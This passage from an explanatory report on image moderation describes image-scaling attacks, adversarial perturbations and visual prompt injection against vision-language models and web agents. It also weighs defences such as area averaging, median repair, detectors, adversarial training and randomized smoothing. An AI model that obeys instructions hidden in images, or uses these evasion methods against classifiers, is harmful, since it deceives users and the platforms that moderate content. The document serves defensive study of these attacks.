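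In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack and used it to make image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent misclassify pictures. A more accurate model does not prevent the attack, because the model receives only the resized picture, and if that picture shows a wolf, "wolf" is the correct label.

A person and a program can therefore review the same upload and disagree, even though each correctly judges the version it receives. It would be worse for moderation if the harmful content showed only at full size, because a classifier could then receive a harmless resized copy while everyone else saw the harmful picture.

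### Why a few pixels can control the copy

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the problem to the way resizing software weights pixels. Each pixel in the copy is a weighted sum of pixels in the original. For a single row, the calculation is

d(p) = Σ w(pβ − u) · s(u)

Here s(u) is the brightness of pixel u in the original row, and d(p) is the brightness of pixel p in the copy. The reduction factor β is 8 if the copy is an eighth as wide. The function w, called the kernel, gives the weights. It is zero outside a window σ pixels wide, which the software moves β pixels for each new pixel of the copy.

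If the window is narrower than the step, the software skips the pixels between one window position and the next. In one of the researchers' examples, a row of nine pixels shrinks to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth old ones, and the second is a copy of the seventh, so the other six old pixels have no effect.

At most a fraction σ²/β² of a picture's pixels affect the resized copy. The table shows this limit for three widely used software libraries when each side is reduced eightfold.

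| Method | Library | Window width | Largest share of pixels that can affect the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | OpenCV, TensorFlow, Pillow | 1 | 1.6% (1 in 64) |
| Bilinear | OpenCV, TensorFlow | 2 | 6.3% |
| Bicubic | OpenCV, TensorFlow | 4 | 25% |
| Area averaging | OpenCV, TensorFlow, Pillow | 8 | 100% |
| Bilinear | Pillow | 16 | 100%, with overlapping windows |

Bilinear scaling appears twice because Pillow widens the window for larger reductions and the other two libraries don't. A platform therefore can't tell from a method's name whether its resizing is safe. The researchers inspected versions from 2020 or earlier, so a platform would also have to check the version it runs.

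Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps one pixel from each 8 × 8 block and ignores the other 63. Area averaging gives all 64 the same weight, so changing one from black to white, a difference of 255 brightness levels, shifts the average by only 255 ÷ 64, or about 4 levels. Shifting it by 100 levels would require changing at least 26 of the 64 pixels, which people are likely to notice.

Tests with 36 people supported this analysis. When the attack targeted Pillow's bilinear or bicubic scaling, they always noticed the second picture in the full-size image. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow versions, they missed most of the attacks once the original was more than five times as wide and high as the resized copy. Accepting very large uploads therefore increases the risk if the resizing method uses a fixed window.

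### Averaging and repair

The simplest defence is to resize images by area averaging. Quiring and colleagues tested it with two attacks designed specifically against it. Both always made the model recognize the intended subject in the resized copy, but they largely overwrote the original picture.

The researchers measured the damage by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares two pictures pixel by pixel. A score above 25 decibels indicates a close match, and they counted anything below 15 as a failed disguise. The two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels. When the attacker could choose the best original for each target, the averages rose to 16 and 12, but parts of the second picture were still visible every time.

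Area averaging takes longer than nearest-neighbour scaling because it processes every pixel, and it can blur detail that a model needs. It also leaves faint traces of the altered pixels. These traces were too weak to make the model recognize the attacker's subject, but they sometimes stopped it from recognizing the original subject.

A second defence repairs the picture before the software shrinks it. A filter identifies the pixels the resizing method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, ignoring neighbours that the method will also use. A nearly black pixel among pale ones in the sheep's wool becomes pale again. A few extreme values barely affect a median, so an attacker would have to change about half the neighbours to control it.

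After this repair, an image-recognition model classified 99.6% to 100% of the attacked pictures as it had before the attack, depending on the library and method. Its classification also stayed the same for about 99% of ordinary pictures. A faster version of the repair, which copies a randomly chosen neighbouring pixel, restored the original classification for 88% to 98% of attacked pictures. Attackers who knew about the median filter had little success until they could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left clear traces.

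Kim and colleagues object that switching to a safer resizing method may cause compatibility problems, and that repairing pixels can reduce image quality. The results for ordinary pictures suggest that the loss of quality matters little when a model has to name an object. It could matter more for small print, where a stroke may be only a pixel or two wide, but the test didn't include small print.

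### Detecting an altered picture

Averaging and repair can keep the planted picture from reaching the model, but they don't reveal that someone tried to plant one. A platform may want to know so it can investigate an account or check a collection of training images. Detection also helps when a platform can't change the resizing software in a product it bought.

*Decamouflage* runs three checks and decides by majority vote whether a picture has been altered. The first shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary picture should change little, so a large difference is suspicious. The second compares the original with a copy in which a filter has replaced each small block with its darkest value. The third counts bright points in the picture's frequency spectrum, where an ordinary photograph usually has one and an altered one has several.

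Kim and colleagues set their thresholds on one collection of images and tested them on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered pictures from another. The vote was right 99.9% of the time when they had set the thresholds using examples of the attack, and 99.8% when they had used only ordinary pictures. In the second case, it missed 0.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the ordinary pictures. The checks took less than 174 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer.

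A broader test confirmed only part of this result. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compared existing checks with new ones on seven combinations of library and resizing method. The attack replaced the whole picture in half the test and changed only a small area in the other half. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage, and guessing would score 50.

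| Check | Whole picture | Small area |
|---|---|---|
| Position of frequency peaks | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Strength of frequencies at expected positions | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| Comparison with a repaired copy | 99.8 | 50.2 |
| Shrinking and enlarging, compared by PSNR | 98.5 | 49.7 |
| Comparison with a repaired copy, patch by patch | 96.5 | 76.4 |
| Counting bright points, as in *Decamouflage* | 50.0 | 50.0 |

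Counting bright points scored 98.9% in the earlier study, but here it caught nothing, though it raised no false alarms. Setting the threshold from the new data raised its accuracy to only 76.7%. Ordinary pictures can also contain several bright points, such as when a car's radiator grille forms a regular pattern.

The two new frequency checks work better because they test the frequencies where the altered pixels would produce peaks. These pixels lie on a regular grid, which adds a repeating pattern to the picture. A defender who knows the size of the copy can calculate where that pattern will appear in the spectrum. For a copy 224 pixels wide, the horizontal peaks fall at multiples of 224 cycles per image. A radiator grille is unlikely to produce peaks at exactly those frequencies.

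Small changes are harder to find because most of the picture is unchanged. The changed area in the table's last column was a box of 225 pixels in a copy of about 50,000, or less than half a percent. The researchers chose it to imitate a trigger planted in training data, but a short line of text in a corner would be about as hard to find.

Attackers who knew about the frequency checks could get around them. One adapted attack lowered the best check's accuracy to about 62%, while the model still recognized the intended subject 99% of the time. Quiring and colleagues expect the shrinking-and-enlarging check to resist such attacks, because the enlarged copy has to keep whatever the shrunken one showed. They based this on how enlargement works and on the libraries' code, and did not try to defeat the check.

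They therefore recommend using both kinds of check together. A majority vote among four of the best checks made no mistakes when the attack replaced the whole picture, but each test used only about 290 ordinary photographs, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### What averaging removes and what it reveals

Image-scaling attacks and the "OBEY" crowd can look alike to a platform because in both cases a small copy shows something that people missed at full size. Correct averaging during resizing removes the content hidden by a scaling attack but preserves what is hidden in the crowd.

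Suppose the crowd picture is 1,024 pixels wide and its four letters need eight cycles per image, as estimated earlier. Each dark stroke is then about 64 pixels wide. An eightfold reduction leaves the stroke 8 pixels wide and averages the sleeves, lapels and shadows in each block into one dark tone, which removes the clothing that hid the letter. In the sheep picture, the wolf depends on isolated pixels, so averaging each of them with dozens of its neighbours almost erases the wolf.

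The table shows what a reviewer could expect from the two ways of shrinking a picture.

| How the picture carries the content | At full size | Copy that keeps single pixels | Averaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated pixels (image-scaling attack) | Looks like slight noise, if anything | Clear | Faint or absent |
| Broad shapes (illusion) | Present but easy to overlook | Usually visible, with some noise | Clear |
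| Fine detail (small print) | Visible to someone who zooms in | Broken or missing | Missing |

If text appears only in the crudely resized copy, someone has probably tampered with individual pixels. If it appears in both copies, it is part of the picture's broad shapes, so changing the resizing method won't remove it.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested generated scenes with instructions hidden in their broad shapes. Area averaging barely lowered the attack's success rate, from 68% to 67%. A check that compared readings of the picture at several scales cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%.

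Platforms that send a model a shrunken copy of an image to expose illusions should make the copy by averaging pixels. A cruder method could introduce content that nobody saw in the upload.

### Advice for deployed AI products

In August 2025, Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* showed that hidden text revealed by resizing the image could influence several AI products in public use. The cybersecurity company then advised developers.

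Its first recommendation is to limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. According to Vohra and Xu, developers can now set Claude's interface to reject an oversized picture with an error message instead of shrinking it. OpenAI's default setting for the models they tested keeps pictures at full size and rejects the largest. A platform would still need a rule for rejected pictures, such as sending them to a person.

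If a product must shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends always showing users the copy that the model receives, even in text-only tools. This works whether the hidden content is made of isolated pixels or broad shapes, but only if someone looks at the preview. In moderation, the uploader may be the one hiding the text, so the preview should go to the human reviewer.

A third measure, which the company considers the most important, is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text inside a picture can trigger a sensitive action, such as sending private data. Unlike a better resizing method, confirmation also limits the harm from an illusion or from plainly visible text that the user didn't notice.

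Quiring and colleagues, who analysed the cause, recommend area averaging. This seems to conflict with Trail of Bits' view that looking for the least vulnerable resizing method is not a robust approach, partly because the two address different ranges of attack. Quiring and colleagues showed that averaging stops attacks that rely on a few heavily weighted pixels, and they tested it against attackers who knew about it. Trail of Bits was concerned with any instruction that reaches a model through a picture, and averaging lets some of those through. A product that must shrink pictures therefore has good reason to use averaging and still ask for confirmation.

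There is little evidence of how vendors responded. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* quotes none of them. AllMind AI, a website that analyses news for its likely effect on share prices, reports that Google acknowledged the research but said the risk arose only if a user had switched off safeguards. If this second-hand account is accurate, Google's answer fits the advice about confirmation but doesn't fix the underlying mismatch, because the user would still see a different picture from the one the model received.

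### Small details that resizing loses

Resizing can also hide content unintentionally. Vohra and Xu give the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. Claude receives a resized copy in which the car is about 6 pixels wide.

In November 2026 the researchers measured this loss for seven models from four vendors, using a version of an optician's letter chart. Each picture showed a random five-character code on a small white label, with a red ring around it so that the model could find it. The codes came in ten sizes, on plain grey backgrounds of four sizes. The researchers recorded the capital-letter height at which each model read the whole code correctly half the time.

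They also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Each model except Qwen answered once from the whole photograph and again from an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. The table gives the readable letter heights in pixels and the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Readable height, picture 1,024 pixels wide | Readable height, picture 8,000 pixels wide | Correct, whole photograph | Correct, with tiles |
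|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 59.2 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 72.4 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 13.7 | 58.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 13.2 | 68.1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | rejected | 38.6 | 65.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | rejected | 50.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 15.1 | 71.5 | not tested |

These results are for the default settings or their equivalents. The researchers predict a minimum readable text height of 10 to 13 pixels in a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, for the models whose services accept it. A model could therefore miss a web address in capitals 8 pixels high, although a person who zoomed in could read it.

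OpenAI's scores for whole photographs are low mostly because the service rejected the photographs for 215 of the 601 questions. When it accepted the photograph, Sol answered 79% of the questions correctly. A rejection produces an error message that a platform can act on, but a service that shrinks a picture may give no sign that anything is missing.

Whether the model's reply gives a warning depends on the vendor. The Claude and Gemini models got some questions right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph, probably because resizing had removed the detail they needed. In about half of these cases, both vendors' models replied that they couldn't tell. In another 43% to 48%, the Gemini models gave a wrong answer and rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100. The Claude models did so in 5% to 9%.

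An unsure reply from Claude is a useful cue to look at the image more closely. Using tiles only when Claude replied that it couldn't tell or gave a confidence below 70 raised Haiku's accuracy from 59.2% to 72.4% and Sonnet's from 72.4% to 82.9%. Both results were within 1.4 points of those from using tiles every time, with 62% to 70% of the image tokens. With Gemini, the same rule scored 2.7 to 3.7 points lower than using tiles every time.

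The rule may work less well in moderation. Each question in the test directed the model to a particular object and offered "not enough detail" as an answer. If a model is asked only whether an upload violates policy and it misses the small print, nothing prompts it to report that it needs more detail. Where such text matters, a platform would do better to use tiles for every large picture.

In another method, the model named the region it needed and then received that region at full resolution. This gave similar accuracy with about 40% of the tokens that tiles used, but it also depends on a question that tells the model what to look for.

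Shrinking a picture makes the word in the "OBEY" crowd easier to read but can erase a caption in the corner. Splitting the picture into tiles preserves the caption but makes the word harder to read. To catch both illusions and small print, a platform has to check the picture at more than one scale.

### Why a closer look helps

Tiles helped even when resizing had removed no pixels. Claude received the photographs at full size for 304 of the 601 questions, and on those questions tiles added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet.

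Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the possible reasons why zooming in helps a model. They collected 2,753 cases in which one of three open models answered a question wrongly from the whole picture but correctly after zooming in. A question could count more than once because they tested each model on copies shrunk by different amounts. In each case, they kept the first view the same and varied the second. One version enlarged the relevant region from the shrunken copy the model had already received, which gave the region more visual tokens but no new information. Another cropped the region from the original picture.

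Even when the first copy the model received had only a seventeenth of the original's pixels, enlarging the relevant region of that copy fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, while enlarging a random region of the same size fixed 1% to 3%. So in many cases the detail had survived the resizing but covered too few visual tokens for the model to use.

Text errors most often required new pixels from the original image. At that level of shrinking, the researchers put half of the corrected text errors in this category, compared with 23% and 41% on the two sets of questions about objects. When the first copy kept a quarter of the pixels, the share for text fell to 23%. Enlarging objects made them easier to recognize up to 6 to 12 times their initial size per side, but text stopped improving at about 4 times and then got worse.

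The three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers told them where to look. When the models had to find the region themselves in the smallest copies, the regions they chose covered the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions. A moderation system must also find the region, usually without a question to guide it. Cutting the whole picture into tiles avoids this search. If the tiles are cut from the original upload, they also keep small print that enlarging the shrunken copy can't restore.

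## Adversarial perturbations: changes that machines register and people miss

An adversarial perturbation makes many tiny changes to an image's brightness, chosen by a computer to push a model towards a wrong answer. The picture looks untouched to a person. An image-scaling attack gives the model a different picture from the one people see, but a perturbation can mislead the model even when both receive exactly the same pixels.

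Moderation software is an obvious target because people who upload forbidden images want it to make mistakes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses small synthetic tests to illustrate how changes nobody would notice could get sexual and similar images past a detector. Versions of CLIP trained to resist such changes withstood them better but were less accurate on unaltered pictures.

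Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) adapts one of the oldest defences to VLMs. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) is about models that act as judges, a task similar to moderation.

A platform choosing a moderation model should check what its developer means by "adversarial". *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google moderation model with 4 billion parameters and describes its training images as adversarial. A generator made those images from scratch to be varied and difficult. Doing well on them is no evidence that the model can withstand tiny changes to an existing photograph.

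Most of the detailed measurements below come from image classifiers built between 2013 and 2019. They help explain the classifiers' vulnerability and the drawbacks of each defence, but they don't show how often a model that a platform might use today would fail.

### The problem as researchers define it

Suppose a classifier gives picture x its correct label, y. The loss, L, is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation, δ, is a list of small changes, one for each brightness value in the picture. The worst perturbation is the one that solves

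maximize L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The limit ε is the most that any value may change. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so with ε = 2 each value can rise or fall by at most two levels. The attack changes the picture to increase the model's loss while the model stays fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce its loss on fixed pictures.

A small ε makes a change hard to see but doesn't guarantee that it is invisible. A faint texture is easier to see in a clear sky than in a hedge, even under the same limit. Researchers use the limit because it is easy to calculate and lets them compare results.

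Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered varied photographs so slightly that the copies were hard to tell from the originals, yet a leading image classifier of the time labelled every copy an ostrich.

The researchers also compared these changes with random noise on pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Changes computed to mislead it made it wrong every time, though they were only about a sixteenth as large as the noise.

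Many of the altered digits also fooled models that the researchers had not used to make them. Among six classifiers, 2% to 87% of the digits altered to fool one also fooled another, depending on the pair. Keeping a moderation model secret therefore gives some protection, but less if the model closely resembles ones that an attacker can obtain.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect on a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, changing the picture from x to x + δ changes the output from w·x to w·x + w·δ. The extra term, w·δ, is a sum over every value in the picture, so it can be large even when each change is tiny.

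A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and each value may change by one brightness level, which is 1/255 of the full range. If every change has the same sign as its weight, they all push the output in the same direction:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the signs are random, about half the changes push the output up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

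√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Both perturbations change every value by one level, and a person would notice neither, but the aligned one moves the output 388 times as far as the random one. If the software converts the output into a probability in the standard way, the aligned perturbation's shift of 5.9 can lower the probability that a picture is harmful from 95% to 5%. The random perturbation would typically change that 95% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

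This explains why a model can classify a grainy photograph correctly but fail on a clean-looking one, and why training on random noise gives little protection against adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on noisy pictures, but the classifiers still misread 86% to 90% of adversarial ones, about the same as the 89% for a classifier trained without noise.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together. If the linear explanation were strictly right, a picture and its adversarial copy would lie on the same piece. They usually lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than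 a path in a random direction.

That result refutes the strict version of the linear explanation, but a looser version may still hold. Small changes could still add up in a network with many pieces, just as a staircase climbs steadily even though each step is flat. Even then, the linear explanation wouldn't account for why training gives models weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

### Useful patterns that people ignore

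*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the patterns adversarial perturbations exploit are real clues to an image's label. Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, however it reaches them. If a faint texture appears more often in photographs of cats than of dogs, training encourages the classifier to use it, just as it encourages the use of ears or a tail.

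They define a feature, f, as any number that software can calculate from a picture, such as a measure of furriness. For a choice between two labels, y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

E is the average over pictures. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary photographs, but a small change to the picture can make it point to the wrong label.

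To test whether such features exist, the researchers built training sets that look mislabelled to people. For example, they might slightly perturb a photograph of a dog until an existing classifier called it a cat, and save it with the label "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on a simplified version of ImageNet |
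|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on the first test. The last row gives the most convincing result. If every dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible dogs will call real dogs cats and score badly. The new classifier could do well only by learning from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

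This account also explains why one perturbation can fool several models. Models trained on similar photographs learn similar faint clues, so reversing a clue misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original model.

The researchers acknowledge other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights without using any real pattern in the data. A platform could perhaps reduce that risk by also checking images with a second model that has different blind spots. This would help less against perturbations of useful features, since the second model has probably learned the same features.

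The two explanations are largely compatible. The linear account describes how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, and the feature account describes which features the model has learned to add up. *Ignition Phase* (2025) treats reliance on non-robust features as the main cause, and the experiment with mislabelled pictures strongly supports that view.

### Why blurring is not a general defence

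If these changes were only fine-grained noise, a platform could remove them by blurring the image. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested the common belief that they are.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks can use fine detail that people barely see. When researchers removed nearly everything but the fine detail from photographs, the images looked almost blank, but a network trained on such images still classified more than half of them correctly. The perturbations that fooled an ordinary network also contained a larger share of high frequencies than natural photographs do.

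But when the researchers added striped patterns to pictures, one spatial frequency at a time, an ordinary network was sensitive to stripes at every frequency except the very lowest. Blurring removes only the high frequencies, so an attacker who expects a blur can look for broader patterns that cause errors. The same reasoning applies to JPEG compression, which researchers had proposed several times as a defence because it discards fine detail.

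Blurring helps reveal the hidden word in the "OBEY" crowd because people can read the word only if it is in the broad shapes. An adversarial perturbation doesn't need to be readable, so it can use whichever frequencies the model responds to, and these can differ from picture to picture.

Blurring also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yin and colleagues trained and tested a network with a low-pass filter in front of it. It correctly identified 70.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.2% for the same type of network without the filter.

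### Are people really unaffected?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave viewers very little time to look at the images, to test the usual assumption that adversarial perturbations have no effect on people.

"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" describes perturbations that fooled ten networks at once. Each network had an added first layer that blurred pictures to imitate the eye's weaker resolution away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel could change by at most 32 brightness levels, which is enough to notice on a screen. Thirty-eight people each saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog".

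The researchers also added each perturbation upside down, as a control to check whether perturbations cause mistakes just by making a picture messier. The upside-down version made the picture about equally messy, but its changes no longer lined up with the picture's contents, and it had almost no effect on two further networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version. In the cat and dog trials, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with it than with the control.

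*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment, and estimates that the upright perturbations raised the error rate by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

Another 50 people did a version of the cat and dog trials with no time limit. Their error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbations and 8.9% with the control. Large perturbations may therefore work partly by hiding details that people need, such as the shape of an ear.

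The researchers then tried much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and set no time limit. Each trial showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, and people chose the one that looked more like a particular thing. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. The table uses a cat as the example. Cohen's d is the size of an effect relative to the variation between people, and a value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

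| The two copies | Effect when ε = 2 (Cohen's d) | Choices above the 50% expected by chance, all sizes of change |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 0.18 | 3 to 5 points |
| Something else pushed towards "cat", and a copy with that perturbation mirrored | 0.20 | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else pushed towards "cat", and a copy pushed towards "truck" | 0.18 | 5 to 7 points |

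The third experiment is the hardest to dismiss. People saw the same pair of images whether they were asked about cats or trucks, and their choices changed with the question, so they can't have been picking the sharper or less damaged copy every time.

The effect on people is real but tiny. With changes of two levels, people in the third experiment made the choice predicted from the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network. Even with changes of 16 levels, people made few mistakes when asked only to name what was in a single picture.

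*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical. It found that agreement between people and networks was weak, varied greatly between pictures, and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled which images and answers people saw. It was responding to earlier experiments, many of which used conspicuous patterns or synthetic images, so its criticism doesn't directly apply to the later study's pairs of nearly identical photographs. It is still a good reason not to generalize from one design.

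A reviewer therefore can't detect a small perturbation by looking, but can still judge the visible picture. If someone perturbs an openly violent photograph so that a classifier passes it, any person who sees it will recognize the violence. But a picture the classifier has passed may never reach a person. Sending people a random sample of passed images would reveal some of these failures, because the selection doesn't depend on the classifier's score.

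Models may also lack the amount of data and range of tasks that human vision learns from. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks became harder to fool after training on more data or on several tasks at once. Current VLMs have trained on much more data and many more tasks than the classifiers of 2018, so they may well be more robust, though this doesn't establish by how much.

### Training on the worst cases

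The most direct defence is to train the model on adversarial pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this on handwritten digits. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model still assigned very high confidence to its remaining mistakes.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the version that became standard. It chooses the model's weights, θ, to solve

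minimize over θ: E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner part finds a damaging perturbation for each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. As the model improves, the software must search again for perturbations that still work.

This makes training slow because every adjustment to the model requires its own search. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the model may also need to be much larger, which adds to the computation.

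In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried to break a model trained in this way on CIFAR-10. With changes of up to eight levels, the model still classified 47% of the pictures correctly, whereas their attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended models to about zero. The training gives no guarantee, because a better search might find perturbations that the researchers missed. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against others.

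Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate at ordinary classification. In tests by Yin and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 96.3% to 87.3%. On foggy pictures it fell from 90% to 73%, because the training made the network rely more on low frequencies, which fog disturbs. Relying more on broad shapes might conceivably help a model detect hidden words, but the researchers didn't test that.

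Suppose the defence raises accuracy on attacked pictures from zero to 47% and lowers it on all others by 9 percentage points. It then improves overall accuracy only if more than about 16% of pictures are attacked. On a platform where nearly all uploads are innocent, it would cause far more mistakes than it prevented.

Those figures come from different networks and from a task with only ten kinds of object, so they can't predict how a moderation classifier would perform. A platform might also accept many false alarms to stop one extremely harmful image. Still, the lower accuracy on ordinary pictures is a good reason to use a robust model as a second check on risky uploads rather than as the only reviewer.

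### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing can prove that no perturbation up to a certain size will change the label a picture receives. The version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds different random noise to many copies of the picture, has a classifier label each copy, and uses the most common label.

The idea is that heavy random noise drowns out a small, carefully aligned change. If 90% of the noisy copies get the label "harmful", a slight shift in the original picture can't suddenly turn most of them "safe". The guarantee covers every perturbation smaller than

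R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64.

R limits the total size of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel. This size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the brightness values, which run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 1 could change one value by 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

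The table gives results for ImageNet, where classifiers choose among 1,000 labels. A picture counts in the middle column only if the classifier labels it correctly and the guarantee covers changes up to the stated size.

| Size of perturbation | Correct with a guarantee | Correct on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

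These sizes are small. In the linear example, changing all 150,528 values by a single level gives a total of √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 1.5. So for the faintest change that an ordinary image file can store across a whole picture, the method could guarantee a correct answer for between 19% and 37% of photographs. The other answers may also stay the same after such a change, but the method can't prove it.

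Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes pictures harder to recognize, so the accuracy in the last column falls. An undefended network of the same type scored 76% in Yin and colleagues' tests.

Certifying one ImageNet picture required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds. At that speed, a million uploads would take one processor about three and a half years. Newer hardware would be faster, but larger models would offset some of the gain.

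Without a certificate, the software needed only 100 copies of a picture and 0.15 seconds. In that mode it gave no answer for 12% of ordinary pictures because no label had a clear enough lead. A platform could send those pictures to human reviewers, but an attacker could then flood the review queue with pictures made to get no answer.

The proof works for any classifier, but the guarantee is useful only if the classifier can recognize noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy pictures, but a platform can't retrain a rented model this way. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, set at 0.1% in these tests, because the software estimates the probabilities from a sample. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so if the model already mistakes a violent image for a safe one, smoothing may certify that wrong answer.

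### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Many researchers hoped for a defence that needed less computation, such as altering each picture before the model sees it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, none of which had a mathematical proof of robustness. Six failed completely and a seventh failed in part. The claims held up for the other two, adversarial training and a variant of it.

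One of the failed defences cropped and rescaled pictures, reduced the number of brightness levels, compressed them as JPEGs, or rebuilt them from pieces of clean photographs. Its developers had reported more than 60% accuracy under attack for the best versions. When Athalye and colleagues designed attacks specifically against this defence, accuracy fell to zero. Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border, and its accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

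These defences had made perturbations harder to find without removing them. The usual search relies on the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Rounding brightness values or adding randomness makes the gradient useless or misleading, an effect Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. A standard search then finds nothing and the model looks safe, but an attacker who accounts for the defence can still find damaging perturbations.

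Transformations used to defend against adversarial perturbations have to leave the picture recognizable, so they preserve most of the patterns the model uses, including some that a perturbation can exploit. Unlike an image-scaling attack, an adversarial perturbation isn't confined to a few predictable pixels that a filter could repair.

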